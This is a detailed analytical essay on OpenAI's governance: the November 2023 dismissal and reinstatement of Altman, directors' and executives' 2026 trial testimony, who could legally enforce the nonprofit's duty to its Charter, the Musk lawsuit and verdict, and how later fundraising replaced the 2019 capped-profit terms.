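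OpenAI's executives also argued with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". In his deposition, Sutskever attributed a similar remark to Toner. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, but that at that point his own answer was "definitely" no.

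That weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that Toner was its strongest supporter. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly disputed his account. In testimony reported by Lopatto (2026), she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Such a merger had some basis in OpenAI's principles, since the Charter promises to assist certain rivals. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Sutskever could not identify.

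On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. The board told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and it offered jobs to OpenAI's other employees. On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

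The board gave way on 22 November. Altman became chief executive again, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer. The old board still won some points. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, and a special committee hired a law firm to investigate what had happened.

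### What the directors said under oath

The 2026 trial revealed much of what the board had left out of its statement. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, which she described as part of a broader pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

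McCauley said in a recorded deposition that when she joined in 2018, she thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". That structure depended on executives keeping the board informed, and she came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Local News Matters reported. Murati supported part of this account in recorded testimony, saying Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

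Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

The directors' complaint was about candour and oversight. They had not dismissed Altman for refusing an order to give up a profitable product. But oversight does affect the choice between profit and the mission, because a board can put safety ahead of revenue only if it knows what the company is about to release. Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of creating an environment that was bad for developing safe AGI.

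The allegation closest to a direct conflict concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Musk's lawyers claimed Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues it did not need one. Sutskever's memo also covered this episode, but he said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had relied on Murati's account and had not asked Kwon, whose opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented.

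### Legal power and practical power

The directors could legally dismiss Altman even if investors objected, and investors could not vote the directors out. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft had a contractual right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how it commercialised OpenAI's technology. That right was much narrower than a right to choose the chief executive.

The director who answered Kwon also had a sound legal point. The directors owed their duty to the charity's purpose, though Kwon spoke as if they owed it to the company's survival. They could have let the company fail if keeping it alive would have defeated that purpose. Sutskever's answer suggests that he disagreed with the remark mainly because he thought the situation in November 2023 was far less extreme than that.

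The board could direct OpenAI's business, but it could not compel employees to stay or investors to put in more money, so its practical power depended on their continued support. OpenAI could not have continued its research if 700 of its 770 employees had resigned, and it relied on Microsoft for its computing and most of its known capital.

The staff's threat to leave became much more serious once Microsoft offered them all jobs. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. According to Luciano-Adams, she added that it made the threats more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Nadella said he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave and he did not want recruiters to hire them away. Both accounts can be true. The offer put enough pressure on the board that Microsoft did not need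 to threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing, and it does not appear to have done so.

The choice of new directors shows how much the board's legal power differed from its power in practice. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others. He objected to two candidates because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI, GeekWire reported. He also said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

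Nadella was right about the board's legal position. Taylor, who now chairs the nonprofit, similarly testified that the outgoing board "technically" appointed the new one. But the outgoing directors were trying to prevent a mass resignation, and Microsoft was ready to hire those who resigned. Ignoring Nadella would have meant risking that resignation, and the directors had already decided the risk was too great.

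### What employees stood to lose

Employees had money at stake as well as their jobs. When the board dismissed Altman, they were waiting to sell some of their equity to Thrive Capital, one of the investors campaigning for him. The sale went through in February 2024 at nearly three times the valuation of a year earlier, according to the Harvard Law Review note on amoral drift. Units worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million at the later one, ignoring dilution and any cap.

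The board also had legal power over the sale, because it controlled the manager that set the terms on which staff could sell. But the board could not make Thrive buy. If the researchers had left, a buyer would have had little reason to pay a price that assumed they would stay.

For an employee who cared only about money, Altman's return was probably the best outcome, because it saved both the company and the sale. Microsoft's offer was the next best. Its estimate of nearly $25 billion averaged about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees, which suggests that Microsoft expected to replace much of the equity they gave up. Staying at a half-empty OpenAI under Shear would have been the worst choice. An employee could therefore threaten to leave with little fear of having to follow through.

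The letter fits the critics' theory that staff with a share of the profits would resist a costly decision, but it does not prove that employees signed for the money. The board had given them almost no explanation, many of them presumably liked Altman, and some may have believed that the mission needed OpenAI to survive. Once most of their colleagues had signed, the rest also had less reason to stay behind. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity and that he changed sides because he feared OpenAI would be destroyed. His lawyer told him not to disclose the equity's value.

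### Whether the clause was empty

One conclusion is that the priority clause had no force once investors and staff opposed the board. The legal scholars Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, quoted by Fried and Reiter, say that directors without shareholders' backing or financial leverage have "largely symbolic" influence. The board reversed the dismissal just three days after describing it as the only way to defend the mission, which supports their view.

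Still, the clause limited what OpenAI's investors could do. They had no legal claim to the profits the board was putting at risk, so they had to campaign, bargain and prepare an alternative employer for its staff.

The Charter clause only removed an objection that investors could have raised in court. It did not reduce their bargaining power. Employees with stakes in the partnership had accepted that the mission could cost them their returns, but they had not agreed to keep working for a board they distrusted. No one has disclosed any agreement by Microsoft not to hire them.

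How much that matters depends on the decision. Dismissing a popular chief executive without an explanation is one of the most provocative things a board can do. If the directors had instead delayed a model for two months because of a specific danger, some employees would have complained, but it is hard to imagine 700 of them resigning. November 2023 is good evidence that the board could not carry through a decision that nearly all the staff opposed, but much weaker evidence about decisions that would have divided them.

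### Fried and Reiter's "double trouble"

Fried and Reiter conclude instead that the board had too much power. They warn that directors who answer to nobody may cause "double trouble" by harming investors and also bringing about the opposite of what the directors think the mission requires.

Their model is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed that a board with a majority of independent directors would protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. The board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private for about 20 years. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the business that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in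 market value during the dispute.

In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls for as long as he wished. The directors had tried to end those sales but instead helped make them permanent. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

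Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors and also damaged the cause of safety. Most of the directors lost their jobs, Altman kept his, and Murati and Sutskever, whom press reports described as among the more safety-minded leaders, eventually left to start competing companies.

Investors risked a loss but did not suffer a lasting one. The sale of staff shares went ahead three months later at a much higher valuation. Fried and Reiter allow for this by saying that the directors harmed "or at least endangered" investors. The danger was real, but it was not equal for all of them. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and might have hired most of its staff, whereas an investor like Thrive could have been left with a stake in a company that had lost most of its employees.

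Their claim about the mission is harder to assess. At Ben & Jerry's the directors wanted sales in Israel to stop, so anyone can check whether sales stopped. OpenAI's mission is that AGI should benefit humanity, and a researcher who leaves to work on safety elsewhere may still be advancing it, as Sutskever may be at his new company, Safe Superintelligence. He testified that he left OpenAI in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. That gives little support to the idea that the crisis drove him out.

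However, shortly after Sutskever left, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, whose work he called the most important for the long term. It was one of the two safety teams whose closure Campbell criticised. And if the directors wanted a chief executive they could oversee, they achieved the opposite, because Altman returned with proof that the staff would follow him, and the directors who had challenged him were gone.

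Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors whom investors could replace. Such directors would almost certainly have spoken to Microsoft first. But removing a chief executive for lack of candour is a normal use of a board's power. Schizer, testifying for Musk, said that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and should not accept unreliable information from a chief executive. OpenAI's directors were unusual in how little they did to secure support before they acted.

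The paper also favours a safeguard that Anthropic adopted, which lets a large majority of stockholders remove the people who guard its mission. OpenAI's investors had no such right, yet with the staff's help they got most of the board replaced in five days. Fried and Reiter's argument therefore fits the view that the clause was empty better than it first appears to. The directors had the authority to start a crisis that could have destroyed the company, but they lacked the support to get what they wanted from it.

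OpenAI formed OpenAI Global, LLC in December 2022, so the paper is wrong to date the company, and Microsoft's 49% interest in it, to the 2019 restructuring. Microsoft committed $1 billion in 2019 and raised its total commitment to $13 billion through deals in 2021 and 2023.

The 2019 board created the structure for a much smaller company with a less dominant investor. By the time the directors fired Altman, Microsoft had committed 13 times as much money as it had in 2019, and OpenAI had a mass-market product. The crisis therefore tested the structure under much greater pressure than it had faced in 2019.

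### Whether better preparation would have changed the result

A third explanation blames the directors. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. His memo named people the directors might want to interview, but he had not spoken to several of them himself and did not recall discussing it with the other directors. He said he had come to learn "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

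Toner testified that the directors did not consult Microsoft or any other investor, obtain Altman's and Brockman's personnel files, or let either man give his side, Lopatto reported. Nadella said he could not get a straight answer about the board's reasons and called the affair "amateur city". Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

The directors had a reason for secrecy before the vote, if they were right that Altman would have used a warning to stop them. That reason disappeared once they dismissed him. In the two days before Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman, they could have published the ChatGPT example or told Microsoft in confidence what Murati had reported. Employees who heard only that Altman had not been candid could not judge whether the board was protecting the mission or settling a personal quarrel.

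The board might have split the staff with a better case, and Microsoft would have found it harder to present itself as a rescuer if 300 employees had signed the letter instead of 700. November 2023 therefore does not prove that no OpenAI board could prevail. But poor preparation does not fully explain the board's defeat. Thrive would have wanted its investment protected however well the board explained itself, and employees would still have risked losing the chance to sell their shares. Murati and Sutskever signed the letter asking for Altman's return even though they knew far more than the public statement disclosed. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against him, and Sutskever had written the memo.

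## Who could enforce the duty to the Charter

The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 tried to use the nonprofit's authority and failed. A later board might not try at all. If OpenAI then put profit ahead of its mission, someone else with the legal right to enforce its duty to the Charter would have to do so.

The most confident account of such a right came in April 2025, when OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, called the duty to the mission legally enforceable and asked them to stop the plan. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and Hart and Zingales, the economists who proposed the idea of amoral drift.

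In a follow-up letter in May, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained how the parts of the structure worked together. The operating agreement put the mission and the Charter ahead of profit. The nonprofit had full control over the management of the business, so its directors could make the business keep to those priorities. The attorneys general, in turn, could hold those directors to the nonprofit's charitable purpose. If the nonprofit had only owned shares in OpenAI, the attorneys general would have lost most of their influence over the business.

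OpenAI's leaders had described the structure in similar terms. When someone asked Brockman online in 2019 why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, he replied that it needed to write its own rules, listing "Fiduciary duty to the charter" first. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that each director had to act to further the mission, and that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors.

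The argument is persuasive as a description of the law, but it ultimately relies on two public officials to enforce the duty. Most of the people who had signed the agreement, sat on the board, given money or stood to be harmed had little chance of enforcing it in court.

### Investors and employees

Investors had a formal advantage because they were parties to the contract. Suppose OpenAI had released a model against the advice of its safety researchers and doubled its revenue. An investor could have claimed that this broke the priority clause. But damages for breach of contract normally put claimants where they would have been if the contract had been kept, and the investor would have been poorer if OpenAI had kept it. Investors would have been more interested in claiming that OpenAI had neglected profit, but they had given up that claim when they signed.

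Delaware law also lets a limited partner sue on the partnership's behalf if the general partner refuses to. Any money recovered goes to the partnership, but a partnership that has just doubled its revenue has no obvious loss to recover.

An investor's interests could still coincide with the mission. If the model had caused a disaster and the resulting lawsuits had destroyed OpenAI's value, investors would have had a loss and a motive to sue. They would have had to prove that OpenAI had put profit first, which is harder than proving that it had misjudged a risk. The harm the clause was meant to prevent would also have already happened. A charitable investor such as Hoffman's foundation might have sued earlier to protect the mission, but it would have had to pay for a case that could reduce the value of its own stake.

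Employees were better placed to notice a breach, and many had joined OpenAI because of its mission. Staff who held units through Aestas, LLC had accepted a version of the clause. But their units gained value when OpenAI made money, and under the 2023 agreement they could lose all their units if they left and refused to give up their legal claims. Not For Private Gain accused OpenAI of coercing departing employees into unusually restrictive agreements not to criticise the company.

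To enforce the duty, a current employee would have had to sue an employer that controlled when they could sell their units, and a former employee might have signed the claim away. Former employees who objected to the restructuring instead wrote to the attorneys general, or told the court in Musk's lawsuit what OpenAI had promised when it recruited them. They didn't need a claim of their own to do either.

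### Directors who lose their seats

A majority of the nonprofit's directors did not need to sue the business, because they could give it orders. A lawsuit would have been useful to a director in the minority who thought other directors were abandoning the mission.

California law lets several parties sue over the misuse of a charity's assets, including the charity itself, its officers and directors, people with certain legal interests in the assets, and the attorney general. OpenAI (2025) described this list in its October 2025 motion asking the judge to decide Musk's case without a trial, and argued that the statute did not apply to a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in her January 2026 ruling (published on FindLaw), because OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in California.

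A director has to file the lawsuit while still on the board. OpenAI cited *Turner v. Victoria*, a 2023 California Supreme Court case, to argue that past directors have no right to sue. The court did let a director who had already sued continue her case after she left the board, so a majority cannot end a colleague's lawsuit by removing the colleague. But the majority could still remove a critic who had not yet sued. Toner and McCauley knew far more than any outsider about how OpenAI's management had treated the board, but they gave up the right to sue over it when they left without filing a lawsuit.

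### Musk's claim as a donor

Musk, who had donated to OpenAI, sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing, and filed a federal lawsuit in August. He and his company xAI eventually made 26 claims. The judge dismissed many of them before trial, including claims that the defendants had breached their duties to OpenAI itself and engaged in self-dealing. Those claims would have come closest to testing how OpenAI's leaders had treated the mission.

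Musk had no stake in the partnership and had not signed its agreement, so he could not sue to enforce the priority clause. He argued instead that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal arrangement in which someone holds property and must use it for a stated charitable purpose. He said the terms of his donations were that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit.

In December 2024 Musk asked the judge to halt the restructuring until the trial. Fortune reported that she indicated she would be inclined to do so if his donations had created a trust, but that without one he would have no right to challenge the plan. At a hearing in February 2025, she asked why Musk gave tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer answered that Musk and Altman had been very close and that their relationship was "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025).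 In March she refused to halt the restructuring because whether the donations had created a trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she thought the possible harm to the public was serious enough to offer an early trial.

OpenAI argued that even a direct donor could not sue unless the donor would get the money back if the charity broke the terms. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as its trustees. In 2005, a California court let a donor sue over a gift to endow a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university had accepted the money but had not hired a qualified surgeon.

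OpenAI said the donor in that case could sue only because the gift would revert if the university broke the terms. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the money would have gone to another medical school, not to the donor. She also relied on a newer edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, which says that a person who creates a charitable trust may sue to enforce it. OpenAI replied that no California court had adopted that part. The judge was therefore following what she called the modern trend, and an appeal court could disagree.

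### Donations through intermediaries

OpenAI also objected that Musk had not given it the money. Most of his roughly $38 million had passed through other charities. Before OpenAI had its tax exemption, he gave to YC.org, a charity that accepted donations on OpenAI's behalf. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund can take a tax deduction immediately, but the organisation running the fund then owns the money, and the donor can only advise it on which charity should receive a grant.

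OpenAI argued that Musk could not take a tax deduction for giving up his money and then sue as though he still had a say over it. It also argued that if anyone had created a trust, it was Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org. OpenAI cited a case in which a donor sued Charles Schwab's charitable fund over excessive fees and lost because he no longer had a legal interest in the money.

Gonzalez Rogers found that case too different to decide this one. The donor there had complained about the fund's fees, which he had never had a right to advise on. Musk had used his right to advise, the intermediaries had sent the money to OpenAI as he asked, and he was now suing the charity that received it. She worried that under the rule OpenAI argued for, only the state could enforce many charitable trusts.

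Her answer settled whether Musk could bring the case, but not whether he had attached terms to the money. OpenAI had good evidence that he had not. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and Musk, who had access to them, did not object. His best evidence was a September 2017 email in which he refused to keep funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit. But he had already made most of his donations by then. He gave just under $10 million after he left the board in February 2018, all of it for office space.

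A donation to a charity can create a trust if it is given for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, but not if the charity may use it as it likes. OpenAI argued that Musk's alleged conditions only repeated what it had already told everyone about itself. The judge replied that a condition can match what a charity already does, since hospitals do medical research anyway. On 15 January 2026 she ruled that a jury should hear the disputed facts, and sent the charitable trust claim to trial along with claims of fraud and unjust enrichment against OpenAI and a claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties.

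### What Musk knew in 2019

The trial did not resolve the question of the trust because the jurors decided that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk argued that the time should run from when he discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. The time can start running before a claimant knows everything. For fraud, OpenAI's lawyers cited a California ruling that it starts when the claimant learns facts that would make a reasonable person suspicious and lead them to investigate.

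Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 for the trust claim and August 2022 for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives a third date, November 2021, which probably applied to the claim against Microsoft, since Musk amended his complaint in November 2024. Musk said he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI answered that he had known enough about the partnership when it began in 2019.

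OpenAI could point to the drafts Altman had sent Musk before the partnership became public, and to Musk's request that Altman make clear Musk had no stake in it. In September 2020, 11 months before the earliest cut-off date, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Musk then wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". He also testified before the trial that he had begun to suspect as early as 2017 that he was being "swindled".

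Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. He knew a for-profit company existed but said he did not know how much of OpenAI had moved into it. The judge had found no evidence that Altman told Musk this or the details of the profit cap. A representative of OpenAI later testified that investors would have to receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in what was left. Musk called the cap "illusory" and said its true extent had been hidden from him.

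This distinction has some merit. A donor who hears that a charity has opened a business may reasonably assume that most of the charity remains outside it. But OpenAI said in its announcement that most of its staff worked for the partnership, and Musk, as a founder, could easily have asked about the rest. Given this evidence, the jury's conclusion is not surprising.

OpenAI's openness in 2019 also helped it in court. Because it had published the purple box and the outline of the profit cap, donors had the information they needed to object and could less easily claim years later that they had not known. The deadline to sue could pass while a donor waited to see whether the nonprofit would keep control.

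### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims too late. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

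Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). OpenAI's lawyer Savitt said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that the only question was when.

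Because a late claim fails even if it is correct, the verdict does not establish whether Musk's donations created a trust, whether OpenAI could lawfully move nearly all its staff and technology into the partnership, or whether the nonprofit received enough in return, the subject on which Hemel and Coates had testified. The verdict also concerns what Musk knew, and the attorneys general were not parties to the case. If someone else with a right to sue brought a claim, whether it was on time would depend on different dates.

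Musk had asked for about $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 recapitalization. On the day of the verdict, he announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Bloomberg Law described the case as heading there with its core claims untested. In the summer of 2026, International Business Times Australia was still reporting the appeal only as a promise. xAI had brought an appeal by then, but in a separate lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

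To succeed, Musk would first have to overturn the finding on timing. Even then, the appeals court would probably send the unanswered questions back to Gonzalez Rogers rather than decide whether the 2019 structure was lawful.

### The public and the attorneys general

OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit everyone, but almost nobody can sue OpenAI for neglecting it. In a 2018 interview, Altman said OpenAI had published its Charter "so the public would hold us accountable". The public could do that by criticising OpenAI or refusing to use its products. To enforce the priority clause, a member of the public would have had to show that OpenAI and its investors meant to give outsiders that right, and nothing in the purple box containing the clause suggests they did.

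Charity law doesn't help the public enforce the duty either. When the California Supreme Court widened the right to sue in 1964, it still wanted to protect charities from harassment by people with no special connection to them. If any of the eight billion people OpenAI hopes to benefit could sue it, lawsuits would take up most of its board's time. The law makes attorneys general responsible for enforcement instead.

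Two state attorneys general had authority over OpenAI: Delaware's, because the nonprofit was incorporated there, and California's, because it held its charitable assets there. Not For Private Gain cites a 1991 Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby*, in which the court said that directors of a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. A deal that clearly threatens the purpose or the assets is not binding, even if directors with no personal interest in the deal approved it.

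This power can stop a large transaction. In 2002 the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company wanted to sell its stake, and Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to prevent the sale. The court found that even a price above market value would not make up for the loss of control. The letter's signatories made the same argument about OpenAI, saying that a nonprofit set up to influence AGI could not buy that influence back, however much money it received.

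An attorney general can also let a private person sue on the state's behalf. Musk applied for that permission and did not get it, according to OpenAI's motion. Permission would have removed the dispute over whether he could sue as a donor.

The attorneys general could enforce the duty to the Charter only indirectly. They oversee the nonprofit's charitable purpose, which is stated in its certificate of incorporation, but the Charter is a separate document and the priority clause is part of a private contract. If OpenAI had refused to stop competing with a safer rival, for example, an attorney general could have cited the Charter as evidence of how OpenAI understood its purpose. The directors could have replied that humanity would benefit more if OpenAI kept competing, and that would have been difficult to disprove.

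The same problem would arise with most decisions about safety. Not For Private Gain accused OpenAI of rushing safety tests to meet a release date, and of breaking a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team. Expecting readers to conclude that the existing structure did not work, the signatories argued that the authorities could and should use the duty to correct such behaviour.

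That is a good reason to keep the duty, but it does not show that the duty had restrained OpenAI. Officials outside the company would have had to learn about a rushed test and then persuade a court that it went against the mission, even though the directors might defend it as a reasonable judgement. The signatories themselves asked the attorneys general to ensure that the board had the information, resources and will to stand up to management.

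A restructuring was much easier to oversee. OpenAI had to disclose its plan in advance, experts could estimate the value of the nonprofit's assets, and investors had made some of their funding conditional on the change. The attorneys general could therefore pressure OpenAI without first winning a lawsuit. After talks with both offices and with civic leaders, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The two attorneys general obtained further conditions before the recapitalization went ahead that October.

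Musk's lawsuit may have added to the pressure, since OpenAI was facing a trial over the same plan. But he did not win an order against it, and no investor, employee or director is known to have sued to enforce the priority clause. State officials succeeded in enforcing the duty by negotiating with OpenAI over what a charity would own and control, and they did not have to prove that OpenAI had ever put profit first.

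## What later fundraising did to the 2019 terms

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI LP in July 2019, and in March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round. Between those dates, OpenAI changed or dropped most of the terms it had announced when it created the partnership. Investors made their money conditional on some of these changes. OpenAI made others before the money arrived, or took them further than investors turned out to need.

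### From open source to distribution

The first change came in April 2020, when the OpenAI charity amended its certificate of incorporation to say that it would "seek to distribute" its technology instead of seeking to open-source it. Open-sourcing a model means publishing it so that anyone can run and alter it, while a company can distribute a model by selling access to it.

Microsoft's exclusive licence already kept OpenAI from open-sourcing one model, and two months after the amendment OpenAI began selling access to its language models. The new wording suited both arrangements, so revenue is a plausible motive. But before Microsoft invested, OpenAI had also held back the full GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and its 2018 Charter predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less research. No public evidence shows that an investor asked for the amendment, and OpenAI had signed the Microsoft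 licence without the amendment.

### Lower caps, then growing ones

The cap on returns fell from 100 times the investment in the first round to about six times for most of Microsoft's later money, so not every new investment weakened the terms. With more to show investors, OpenAI could bargain for a lower cap.

When Microsoft made its largest investment in OpenAI, $10 billion in January 2023, the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC kept the clause placing the Charter above investor returns. It also added a warning to view any investment in the spirit of a donation, which made the language blunter than in Microsoft's first investment.

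The financial terms became more favorable to investors. The cap on their returns would rise every year from 2025, by 20% according to press reports. Some increase was arguably justified, because a fixed cap is worth less the longer an investor waits. But at 20% a year, the cap would double in less than four years. Microsoft's target of $92 billion would have reached about $570 billion after ten increases if OpenAI had paid nothing in the meantime. An investor whose stake started below its cap and grew by 15% a year would never have reached the cap.

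No public record shows who proposed the increase. The most likely explanation is Microsoft's bargaining power, since the increase came with Microsoft's investment, by far the largest OpenAI had received, and Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing.

### Money with a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The amount raised was about 50 times everything donors had given OpenAI in its first five years. If OpenAI did not replace its 2019 structure with that of a more conventional for-profit company within two years, the new investors could turn their money into debt, which OpenAI would have to repay whether or not it made a profit. The 2019 investors had agreed that they might never receive a payment.

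The next round, in spring 2025, added to the pressure. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that led it, could hold back at least $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to restructure, writing that investors wanted to back it but, with so much capital involved, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. Reports in January 2025 valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which the group estimated at between 9% and 19% of the company.

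Five months later OpenAI reversed its plan on control. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and become "a significant shareholder" in it. The caps on returns would still be removed.

Altman explained why in his letter to employees that month. He wrote that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". Now that there were many strong AGI companies, OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

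Altman's explanation follows partly from the cap's purpose. OpenAI had designed the cap for a future in which it made extraordinary profits, and if several companies compete to sell similar systems, perhaps none of them will make that much. But investors would have had little reason to insist on removing a cap that nobody expected to reach. His explanation works better as a point about raising money, because an investor who can buy ordinary shares in a rival laboratory will ask OpenAI for ordinary shares too.

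### What the nonprofit received for the cap

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Shareholders' returns were no longer capped.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That would take average growth of nearly 17% a year. OpenAI called the extra shares "significant additional equity" but did not say how many.

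On Schizer's figures for the 2023 terms, exchanging the right to the excess for a 26% share benefits the nonprofit only if OpenAI pays out less than about $364 billion over its lifetime. Under those terms, other investors were due $269 billion before the nonprofit's right to the excess began to pay. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $260 billion from a 26% share, compared with $731 billion under the 2023 terms.

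These sums leave out the warrant, the investors who joined after 2023 and the yearly increases. If the increases had applied to every investor for five years, with nothing paid out, the other investors would have been due about $669 billion, and the break-even point would have been about $905 billion. So the 2023 terms had already begun to make the nonprofit less likely to receive the excess, two years before OpenAI abolished the cap.

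Not For Private Gain said it would be pleased if the shares and the warrant together matched the expected value of what the nonprofit had given up. Otherwise, it would consider the deal a loss for the public. OpenAI had not disclosed enough about the warrant or the old caps for outsiders to tell whether they matched. The group also worried that the warrant could tempt the Foundation to favour speed, since a delay might make it miss the 15-year deadline.

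A shareholder's percentage stake also shrinks each time the company sells new shares. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that if the whole $122 billion raised in March 2026 came from selling new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3% but rose in value to some $190 billion.

### Who can remove the directors

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Shareholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, a power the limited partners of 2019 never had, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period.

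Shareholders' power to remove directors is hard to use. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the removal needs the support of about 90% of all other shares. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. But the Foundation's protection weakens as its stake shrinks, and a director who expects to lose such a vote may give way before anyone calls one. In 2023, investors helped get most of the board replaced even though they had no vote.

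The nonprofit lost its claim to govern AGI. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI at the time, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. Since the recapitalization, those rights have covered AGI too. Not For Private Gain called this a "poignant loss", though it accepted that investors in a listed company might have found the old arrangement hard to accept.

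The table draws mainly on the group's comparison of the three arrangements.

| Term | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority clause | Mission and Charter ahead of profit in every decision | At best, directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests | Mission alone on safety and security, balancing on everything else |
| Nonprofit control | Manages the business through the general partner | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints and can remove directors, and can halt releases on safety grounds |
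| Cap and excess | Capped returns, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Not mentioned; OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 that the caps would go | No cap and no excess; 26% of the shares and a warrant |
| Directors' independence | Only a minority may hold stakes, and they may not vote where interests conflict | No requirement | A majority of the company's directors must be independent, in the company board's own judgement |
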